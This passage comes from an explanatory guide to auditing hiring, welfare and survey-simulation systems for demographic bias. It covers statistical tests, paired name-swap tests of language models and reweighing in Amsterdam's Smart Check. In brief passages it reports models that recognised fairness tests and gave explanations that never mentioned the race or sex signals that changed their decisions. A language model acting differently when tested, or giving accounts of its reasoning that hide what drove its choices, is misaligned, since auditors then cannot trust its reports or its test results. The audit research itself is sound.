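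The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. The rows for applications and people differ because someone who applied to several positions counts several times in the applications row but only once in the people row. Dividing the last row by the number of applications gives the average gap in the flagged positions, 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. The flagged positions received a disproportionate share of applications, perhaps partly because a significance test detects a gap more easily where many people apply.

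Even grouping similar jobs together hid most of the disparities. In computer and mathematical occupations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the problem with pooling by describing a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still select men and women at equal rates overall.

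### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing many positions creates false alarms. An auditor who tests 1,000 perfectly fair positions at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant results. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

The auditor first sorts the results by p-value, smallest first. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. She compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that amount, and so on. Then she finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and all those before it. Here is an invented example with five positions.

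| Position | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the auditor would also have flagged position 4. In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, and on Asian applicants from 75 to 47. For Hispanic applicants, the number fell from 46 to 6, so most of those results could have been due to chance.

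The corrected figures are the better basis for claims about how common the problem is. An employer deciding which of its positions to investigate should start with the longer list, because rechecking a fair position takes little effort.

### What the hiring study leaves open

About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the people and the positions affected. They are probably right about the totals, but nobody knows whether adverse impact is more or less common in the positions they could not test.

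The results also don't prove that any employer broke the law, since a low ratio only starts a legal inquiry. The study had no data on how well applicants would have done the job or whom employers finally hired. Other vendors' tools, such as those that read résumés, may behave differently. But the study is strong evidence that a vendor can pass a pooled audit while many of its models fail. Even so, New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let a vendor pool data from several employers.

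Looking at each position separately can miss a different harm, which is that some people who apply for many jobs are rejected every time. Of the applicants who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the four decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all of them.

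The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But in a simulation where people applied more widely to jobs connected with their earlier choices, they needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

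Bommasani and colleagues suspect that reliance on a single vendor causes the repeated rejections. They point to an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers, in which the same fictional person was rejected everywhere about as often as expected by chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment used equally appealing fictional applicants. Real applicants differ in ability, and even unconnected recruiters would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Still, the shared games do give people fewer independent chances. The company reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect every application they make during that period.

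### Testing small groups

When a pool has fewer than 30 people, the z-test's approximation becomes unreliable. *Employee Selection Procedures*, from the US Labor Department office that checks federal contractors (OFCCP), gives Fisher's exact test as the standard alternative. Suppose an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 8 of 10 from another. The auditor calculates the chance that the first group would get three or fewer of the 11 places if the employer had drawn names at random. That chance is 3.5%, which is above the office's 2.5% limit, so the gap is not statistically significant. The z-test would have given 2.2, a significant result.

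An exact test prevents overconfidence, but it can't make up for missing evidence. The federal guidelines let regulators look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. An auditor who combines these data should compare the groups within each job first and then add up the gaps. If ten jobs each have 30 applicants per group, and the employer selects 50% of group A and 70% of group B for each job, no single job has a significant gap, but the combined z is 5.0. If five of the jobs favoured group A instead, the gaps would cancel out, so the auditor needs to check that they all favour the same group.

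Merging small groups also produces larger numbers, but Bogen (2024) warns in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that a merged category can mislead if results are skewed within it. If an employer selects 30% of one small group and 70% of another of the same size, the merged rate of 50% hides the difference.

Leaving a group out of an audit hides any unfairness to it. New York City lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. In a dataset as large as the pymetrics one, such a category could contain 67,000 people, far more than a test needs, so a minimum number of people would be a better rule than a minimum percentage. When a group is too small to test, Bogen suggests talking to the people affected, which can reveal a problem even if it can't measure it.

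### Which groups to compare

Auditors cannot test every possible group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability already make 80 combinations. But checking each attribute separately can miss a group for which the system performs badly, as it did with the screening model that misdiagnosed only young women.

In the pymetrics data, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and 56 showed adverse impact on Black women. Those 56 positions received 44% of Black women's applications. The equivalent share was 26% for all Black applicants and 35% for Black men. Because the share for Black men was also above 26%, the gap between 44% and 26% does not show that Black women fare much worse than Black men.

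Part of the explanation is that the four-fifths rule compares each group with the most selected one, and the highest observed rate tends to rise by chance as the number of groups grows. Suppose every group has 100 applicants and a true selection rate of 50%. With two groups, the observed rates will typically be about 47% and 53%, a ratio of 0.89. With eight groups, the lowest and highest will typically be about 43% and 57%, a ratio of 0.75, which fails the rule even though the true rates are equal. The ratios in the hiring study seem to show this effect. Averaged across positions, they were 0.84 for Black applicants, but 0.80 for Black women and 0.81 for Black men. Naming one comparison group in advance avoids the problem.

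Angelina Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that the setting should determine which combinations of attributes to test. An auditor can start with legally protected groups and those that have historically faced discrimination in the field. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, the idea that people can face distinct harms because of a combination of attributes, using only four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

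The right categories also depend on the country. Caste matters in India, and ethnic categories such as Romani matter elsewhere. In the pymetrics data, applicants all over the world had to choose from American racial categories, although their most common city was London. The "Asian" selection rate can therefore group a Londoner whose grandparents came from Bangladesh with an engineer in Mumbai, and it cannot be used to detect a disparity between castes. Legal categories can also be more specific than the ones researchers choose. American employment law protects workers aged 40 and over, but Wang describes a popular test of language models that compares people over 60 with everyone younger.

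Her broader argument is that a method built for one identity does not automatically work for another. One well-known benchmark took a sentence expressing the stereotype that women should not work in science and technology and replaced "women" with other groups, including Asians, for whom the sentence is not a stereotype and may be the opposite of one. Similarly, an auditor might reasonably count someone of mixed race in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Women are about half the population almost everywhere, but the expected share of American Indians and Alaska Natives depends on the place, since they make up about 3% of the United States and 22% of Alaska.

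Some experiments support this argument. Wang cites studies in which hate-speech detectors worked better when researchers designed them for a specific group. Wang also cites a comparison of 19 methods for handling changes in data, in which the results varied with the attribute as well as the dataset. These studies concern tasks other than hiring, so they don't show how often a hiring audit would go wrong.

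She also accepts that many measures transfer well, and that reusing one can draw attention to a neglected group, such as disabled people. She asks anyone who reuses a method to explain why it fits. This is easy for the impact ratio, since losing a job harms anyone. It is harder to justify copying the list of groups, or the way of finding out who belongs to them, from one audit to the next.

### Self-reported, observed and inferred data

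Auditors have three main ways to find out which group someone belongs to.

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | People describe themselves on a form | Many don't answer, and those who do may be unusual |
| Observed | Someone else judges by appearance or other visible signs | The observer may be wrong |
| Inferred | A formula predicts the group, for example from surname and address | Errors can be frequent and uneven |

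Bogen reports that experts strongly recommend self-reported data for measuring disparities, because other methods are less likely to match people's own experience. But the best source depends on how discrimination might happen. If an interviewer rejects people she takes to be Black, the relevant fact is how she perceives them, even if they describe themselves differently.

Self-reported data can mislead if people's willingness to answer is related to the result. Suppose 1,000 members of group A apply and the employer selects 500. If half of the selected applicants state their race, but only 30% of the rejected applicants do, the auditor will count 250 selected among the 400 who answered, a selection rate of 62.5% instead of 50%. Asking applicants before anyone knows the result makes this error less likely.

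Observed and inferred data contain wrong labels, which usually make a gap look smaller. Job 1 had 1,000 applicants from each group. If a formula puts 20% of each group in the other one, the people labelled A are 800 real members of A, of whom the employer selects 400, and 200 members of B, of whom it selects 140.

| | Correct labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group A selected | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |
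| Group B selected | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The employer has treated everyone exactly as before, but the job now passes the four-fifths rule.

The effect is worse for minorities. If group A has 200 applicants and group B has 1,800, a formula that is right 90% of the time for each group labels 360 people as A, and half of them belong to B. The measured rates are 60% and 70%, so the measured gap is half the true one and the ratio is 0.86. An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong, perhaps from a sample of people who also stated their race, can correct for this. In the example with equal groups, the measured gap of 12 points is 60% of the true one, so dividing 12 by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points.

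The correction assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected. A formula based on addresses may correctly classify mainly group members who live in segregated areas. If employers select these people less often than other members of the group, the inferred data can exaggerate the gap instead.

### Privacy and the risk of categories

Collecting demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to protect. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could expose them to persecution. Software that guesses gender from photographs misgenders some people, and Wang regards this as a different kind of harm from a wrong guess about race or age. Published results can also reveal what happened to individuals. If an audit reports that an employer selected none of its three disabled applicants, everyone who knows those applicants learns that they were turned down.

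Bogen notes that official definitions of disability can be much narrower than the way people see themselves, so an audit based on them may overlook some disabled people. Free-text answers don't solve this problem, because somebody still has to sort them into categories. LinkedIn, for instance, tells users that it may categorise someone who writes "Korean" as "East Asian". Bogen recommends involving the affected communities before collecting data, and explaining to people how the organisation may reclassify their answers.

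Some measurements don't require demographic data about individuals. For example, an auditor can compare results between postcodes with different racial make-ups, provided she presents them as differences between places and does not assign a race to each resident. When individual data are necessary, the institution can keep them from the staff who make decisions, replace names with codes, and delete the records after the audit.

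Having no data is also risky, because an institution then can't find or rule out a disparity. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The agency had used those reports to look for signs of discrimination, though they covered staff rather than applicants and so couldn't reveal a faulty screening test. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from collecting demographic data or sharing it with researchers. An outside body can hold the sensitive records instead, as in the DUO case, where the national statistics office supplied the counts by origin.

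## Testing whether a changed demographic detail changes the result

An auditor without demographic data on real applicants can still check whether a system reacts to a demographic detail, because she can write the applications herself. She takes one application, makes a copy in which only the name differs, runs both through the system, and compares the results. This test would have been unnecessary for the Austrian job-seeker model, because its published coefficients gave the effect of sex directly. A language model that reads résumés has no such coefficients, so the test is the most direct way to find out whether a detail affects the result.

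### How a paired test works

The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications under different names. For software, it has five steps:

1. Collect many realistic cases, such as anonymised résumés and real job postings.
2. Make two versions of each case that differ in one demographic signal, such as a name.
3. Run each version separately, with the instructions and settings that the institution uses.
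4. Count the pairs in which the decision changes, and in which direction.
5. Repeat the test with two names from the same group, to see how often decisions change for other reasons.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 invented pairs and gets these results.

| | Name B invited | Name B rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name A invited | 520 | 60 |
| Name A rejected | 30 | 390 |

Name A gets 580 invitations and name B gets 550, so the average change is three percentage points. The decision flips in 90 pairs, or 9%. She should report both figures, because if the flips had split 45 to 45, the average change would have been zero even though changing the name would still have changed the result in 9% of pairs. If swapping two names from the same group (step 5) also flips 9% of decisions, the system is erratic but may not be reacting to the group.

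McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one group more than chance would explain. If the group made no difference, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

The paired test statistic here is 29² ÷ 90 = 9.3, well above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. The z-test for two separate groups of applicants would give 1.35 for the same invitation rates, which is not significant. Pairing is more sensitive because the two versions have identical qualifications, so differences between applicants don't add noise to the comparison.

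### Which way language models lean

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. The researchers used 24,024 pairs, each with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name, and about 6,000 real American job postings.

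The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the bias reversed because developers changed how they train models after the initial training on text. The timing fits this explanation, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and they did not test the cause.

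The averages also understate how often changing the name changed the decision, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the 3.01-point gap, but its decision changed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The published figures imply that about 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 favoured the White name. Without control pairs of names from the same group, we can't tell how many of the changes were due to race.

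### Adding a realistic setting

A model that passes a simple paired test can still fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés with names that signalled race and sex. Every prompt also included an instruction not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

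The researchers then added a real employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and 15 with some individual versions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

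Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An auditor therefore has to test the employer's exact prompt and retest it after any change. The auditor can't rely on the model's explanations instead. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the demographic signal, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

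Newer models have since replaced all of these. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models: the open models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and the closed models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic profiles in each field and changing only the names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

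This result is encouraging, but it does not overturn the earlier one. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, without the employer details that had brought out the gaps in 2025. The small differences could be due to the newer models, the simpler prompts or both. Settling this would require running the newer models with the realistic prompts.

Their study is more useful as a guide to testing. When the models ranked four identical applications with different names, they always declared a tie. When asked later what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. A tie in such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model ranks real candidates, who are never identical. The researchers therefore also mixed applications of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level. When the models described the purpose of these tests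 in their own words, only 2% of their answers identified them as fairness tests.

They also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. When a test finds no disparity, the report should always state how large a gap the test could have missed.

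Two other findings concern errors that an auditor can introduce. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic signal, so auditors should randomize the order. In one side test, the Black and White names had ended up on applications of different quality, and an apparent racial effect of 0.32 rating points shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared the same applications.

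### Different questions and different signals

The direction of bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models, including the long-superseded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and in every case the average estimate was higher for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Most models in the interview test by Gao and colleagues had favoured women, so an employer that tested only invitations could miss a gap in pay offers that favours men.

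However, the male and female versions differed in more than the applicant's sex, since a résumé might describe a man as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four of the models. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the original gap thus came from how the résumé described the person, which is a reason to change one signal at a time.

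Models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and sex from a résumé even without a name. In a Singapore study, *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 anonymous résumés and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The models they tested could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these details alone, mostly from languages, and sex nearly as well. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese male markers ranked highest on average, and those with Indian and Malay markers generally ranked lowest. In the American tests, by contrast, recent models tended to favour minorities.

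A hobby such as robotics may be relevant to a job, so part of the difference could be legitimate. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the language, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models they tried, although none of the job advertisements required a particular language. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so the gaps measure how models react to strong cues and don't show how often they discriminate in practice.

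Signals meant to indicate the same group can give opposite results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced significant racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the gap's direction in 32% of cases for race and 23% for sex.

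Models often miss demographic signals. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models tested, identified a user as Black 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A name test that finds no gap may therefore show only that the model didn't infer race from the names. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals that people actually give, checking what else each one conveys, and reporting the results for each separately.

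### What paired tests miss

A name can suggest an applicant's age, income or education as well as their race and sex. A test that compares an old-fashioned name from one group with a fashionable name from another is therefore partly a test of age. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, warns that Hispanic names also suggest that someone was born abroad, so they do not isolate ethnicity.

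This problem may be smaller than it seems. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) analysed employers' responses to 76 first names in a field experiment and found that race and sex explained nearly all the variation between names. If employers had been reacting mainly to class, their responses to names within the same group should have differed more. But the experiment tested human employers with a carefully chosen set of names, and a language model may have learned other associations. It is therefore sensible to use many names from each group and check whether a few of them produce the whole gap.

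A more serious limit is that a paired test leaves everything else in the record unchanged, including proxies. Suppose a screening tool rejects only applicants who have been out of work for more than six months. This applies to 300 of the 1,000 women who apply and 100 of the 1,000 men. Changing a woman's name to a man's never changes the decision, so the tool passes every paired test. It still accepts 700 women and 900 men, an impact ratio of 0.78.

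The hospital algorithm that predicted costs would also have passed this test, because race was not one of its inputs. Swapping names could not have revealed the disparities in pymetrics' hiring models either, because they scored people on games. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that sex cannot be separated from the work and family lives that come with it, swapping the name on a résumé changes only a small part of what the résumé conveys about sex.

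An auditor can also change suspected proxies. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges over those from two mostly white ones of similar standing. But an auditor can only change the proxies she thinks of, so she also needs to count the results for real applicants.

### Language models that answer as members of a group

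A changed name should make no difference in hiring, but in customer research a changed demographic detail is supposed to change the answer. Companies and researchers now ask language models to answer surveys as, say, a woman in her thirties, and treat the results as a sample of that segment. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists opinion estimates, market research and trial runs of questionnaires among the uses. Esomar, an association for the research industry, has published guidance for buyers of such data. Testing these answers means comparing them with real people's, because a model can change its answer too little, too much or in the wrong way.

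In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared the answers of four models from 2023, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people. The experiment covered 16 American groups that differed in race, sex, age or disability. Some participants answered for their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The questions included what it is like to be a member of the group, what the person thinks about immigration, and whether a message is offensive. The researchers collected 100 answers from each group and each model.

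The researchers first measured whether the models sounded more like members of the group or more like outsiders imitating them. They used six measures of similarity, based on shared words, shared meaning and the position each answer took on a five-point scale. On the question about life in the group, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. In one answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision began by saying that it could not "visually observe the nuances" of the border. There was no such effect on the question of whether messages were offensive.

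Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to the training data. People writing online rarely say who they are, so when a group's name appears, the writer may well be an outsider. They argue that the result is harmful because outsiders have long spoken for disabled people and other marginalised groups, and a model that imitates outsiders continues the practice.

The researchers then measured how varied the answers were, using the share of unusual words, differences in meaning and the number of scale points covered. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the scale's five points. When answering as non-binary people, for example, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants described a wider range of experiences, including using more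 than one set of pronouns. The researchers call this flattening and attribute it to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

For cases where simulation is still worthwhile, such as a pilot study that people will later repeat, they tested three alternatives:

- **Using a name instead of a label.** Answers as "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to those of real Black men than answers as "a Black man". The method worked less well for White people.
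- **Making the model's choice of words more random.** This increased variety somewhat, but GPT-4 produced nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers.
- **Using other kinds of description.** If the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas, personal descriptions that mention pets and favourite meals, or even star signs, produced at least as much variety as demographic labels, without suggesting that people think alike because of their race or sex.

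### Too little variety within groups, too much difference between them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson expected the problems to last for as long as developers trained models in the same way. A test of later models supports them in part. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared two Claude and two Llama models, all now superseded, with real answers to an American survey and an international one. They measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

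share explained = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. This finding is compatible with flattening, although Chen and colleagues present it as the opposite. When a model makes the members of each group sound more alike but keeps the group averages the same, group membership explains more of the total variation. For example, suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, so that the variance between them is 0.04. If the variance within each group is 1, group membership explains 4% of the total. If a model gets both averages right but cuts the variance within groups to 0.1, membership explains 29%.

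The exaggeration matters for anyone choosing whom to target. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of that decision, the models made gaps between segments two to four times too large and picked the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. They also predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of the most common answers among people with the same characteristics. On the international survey, every model was at least 11 percentage points less accurate than the table. Larger models did not stereotype less.

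Adding more demographic detail is not a reliable fix. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found no clear overall improvement from it in two open models, and results for some subgroups got worse.

A simulated sample can also match the overall percentages without matching how individual people answer. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared people's full sets of answers to 100 questions. It measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, then divided a high percentile of these distances by the same figure calculated with other real people in place of the simulated ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulated sample was as good as another human sample, and higher ratios are worse. On the international survey's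 American respondents, the six main models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, worse than the 1.16 obtained by drawing each answer independently at random from the real percentages.

### Questions that simulated respondents can help with

Simulated respondents have done better when the question is about an average. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compared them with 57 real surveys about ideas for personal care products, each with 150 to 400 participants. The simulated answers closely matched the real ones in both the spread of people's willingness to buy and the ranking of the products. A company that wants to drop the weakest of ten ideas could reasonably use such a ranking.

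Language models can also help researchers choose which experiments to run. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4's predictions of the average effects in American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in training. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated participants got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments, though not always the size. They recommend using simulation to choose what to test on people.

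However, in the 2024 study, GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how an effect would differ by sex or ethnicity. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and found only a weak correlation between how closely simulated answers resembled real ones and how well they predicted the effects of a treatment.

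A company that wants to know what older women think of a product therefore needs to ask some of them. It can then check the simulation against their answers to the same question. If the two sets of results differ on how older women compare with other segments, the company should rely on the women's answers.

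## Repairing, withdrawing and monitoring a system

When a check finds that a system treats a group unfairly, the institution can repair the system or stop using it. Each option addresses a different cause, so the institution needs to know the cause before it chooses.

| Option | What it can fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | A target that misrepresents the goal, as medical cost did for illness | Inputs that are less informative about one group |
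| Collect better data | Missing outcomes, wrong labels or weak inputs | A harmful response to an accurate score |
| Reweigh the training records | A link between group and outcome that the institution has reason to distrust | Mistakes in individual records, or gaps between other groups |
| Set thresholds by group | A gap in one chosen rate, without retraining the model | Poor ranking within a group |
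| Change the decision rule | Harm that comes from what a high or low score leads to | Inaccurate scores |
| Withdraw the system | Future harm from that system | Past decisions, or bias in whatever replaces it |

The target is worth checking first, because if it is faulty, the other repairs leave the model predicting the wrong thing. If the hospital in the cost example had only lowered the threshold for Black patients, more of them would have entered the programme, but the software would still have ranked patients by cost rather than illness.

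Group thresholds are quick to introduce, but they can have drawbacks. In the Austrian audit, adjusting decisions by sex nearly closed the gap between women and men but left more people who needed help without it. Group thresholds also treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. American law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, note that group thresholds for loans may also face legal challenges.

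Changing the decision rule can help even if the model stays the same. A benefits agency could respond to a high score by phoning the applicant to correct her form instead of visiting her home. The model would make as many mistakes as before, but each one would do less harm.

### How reweighing works

Reweighing, one of the repairs in the Austrian audit, changes how much each past record counts. Suppose an agency has 100 records of past applications, 40 from group A and 60 from group B. Caseworkers flagged 20 in group A and 15 in group B, or 35% of all records. If group had made no difference, they would have flagged 35% of each group, or 14 records in A and 21 in B. Each record's weight is the expected number of records with the same group and flag status, divided by the actual number.

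| | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A, flagged | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Group A, not flagged | 20 | 26 | 1.30 |
| Group B, flagged | 15 | 21 | 1.40 |
| Group B, not flagged | 45 | 39 | 0.87 |

After weighting, 35% of each group counts as flagged, so a proxy for the group is less useful to a model trained on these records.

Reweighing does not correct any individual record. Suppose caseworkers flagged 20 people in group A, six of them by mistake. Reweighing reduces the influence of all 20 records equally, so the six mistakes still make up 30% of the group's flagged records, and the model can still learn to flag people like them. Rechecking the files would remove the mistakes, but it takes more work.

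Reweighing also balances only the groups used to calculate the weights. If the 20 flagged people in group A were 16 of its 20 men and 4 of its 20 women, the weighted rates would be 68% for men and 12% for women, hardly closer than the original 80% and 20%. The method also removes the difference between A and B even when that difference is real. If people in group A did make more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because the forms were not in their first language, the weights would hide a problem that the agency could fix by translating the forms.

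### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam reweighed its training records while developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city's investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

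Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications, and it hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city cared more about keeping vulnerable people out of debt than about catching fraudsters, since anyone who is paid too much has to repay the excess.

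The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so officials ran the reporters' tests themselves and returned the totals. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have altered the numbers but saw no sign of it. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, which is a more practical weakness.

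The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse also published several measures for this model by nationality.

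| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. This aim is reasonable but less strict than equal false positive rates (the third row). If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, and the share who needed investigating had stayed the same, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

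The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which institutions rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

### What the reweighing changed

The city gave less weight to the records of non-Western applicants investigators had considered worth investigating, and more weight to the records of those they had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

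Reweighing by nationality widened other gaps. Parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this difference grew. The city had not checked for this. The gap in the last row of the table also widened, because a model that flags fewer non-Dutch applicants keeps mainly the strongest cases, so a smaller share of those flags is wrong. If it flags more Dutch applicants, it includes weaker cases, so a larger share of those flags is wrong.

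Some fairness gaps can shrink together, so Lighthouse's conclusion that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another is too strong. The proofs that fairness measures conflict concern exact equality. Flagging fewer innocent non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would have narrowed the gaps in the first three rows. More informative inputs could have reduced the errors in both groups.

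### The objections of the Participation Council

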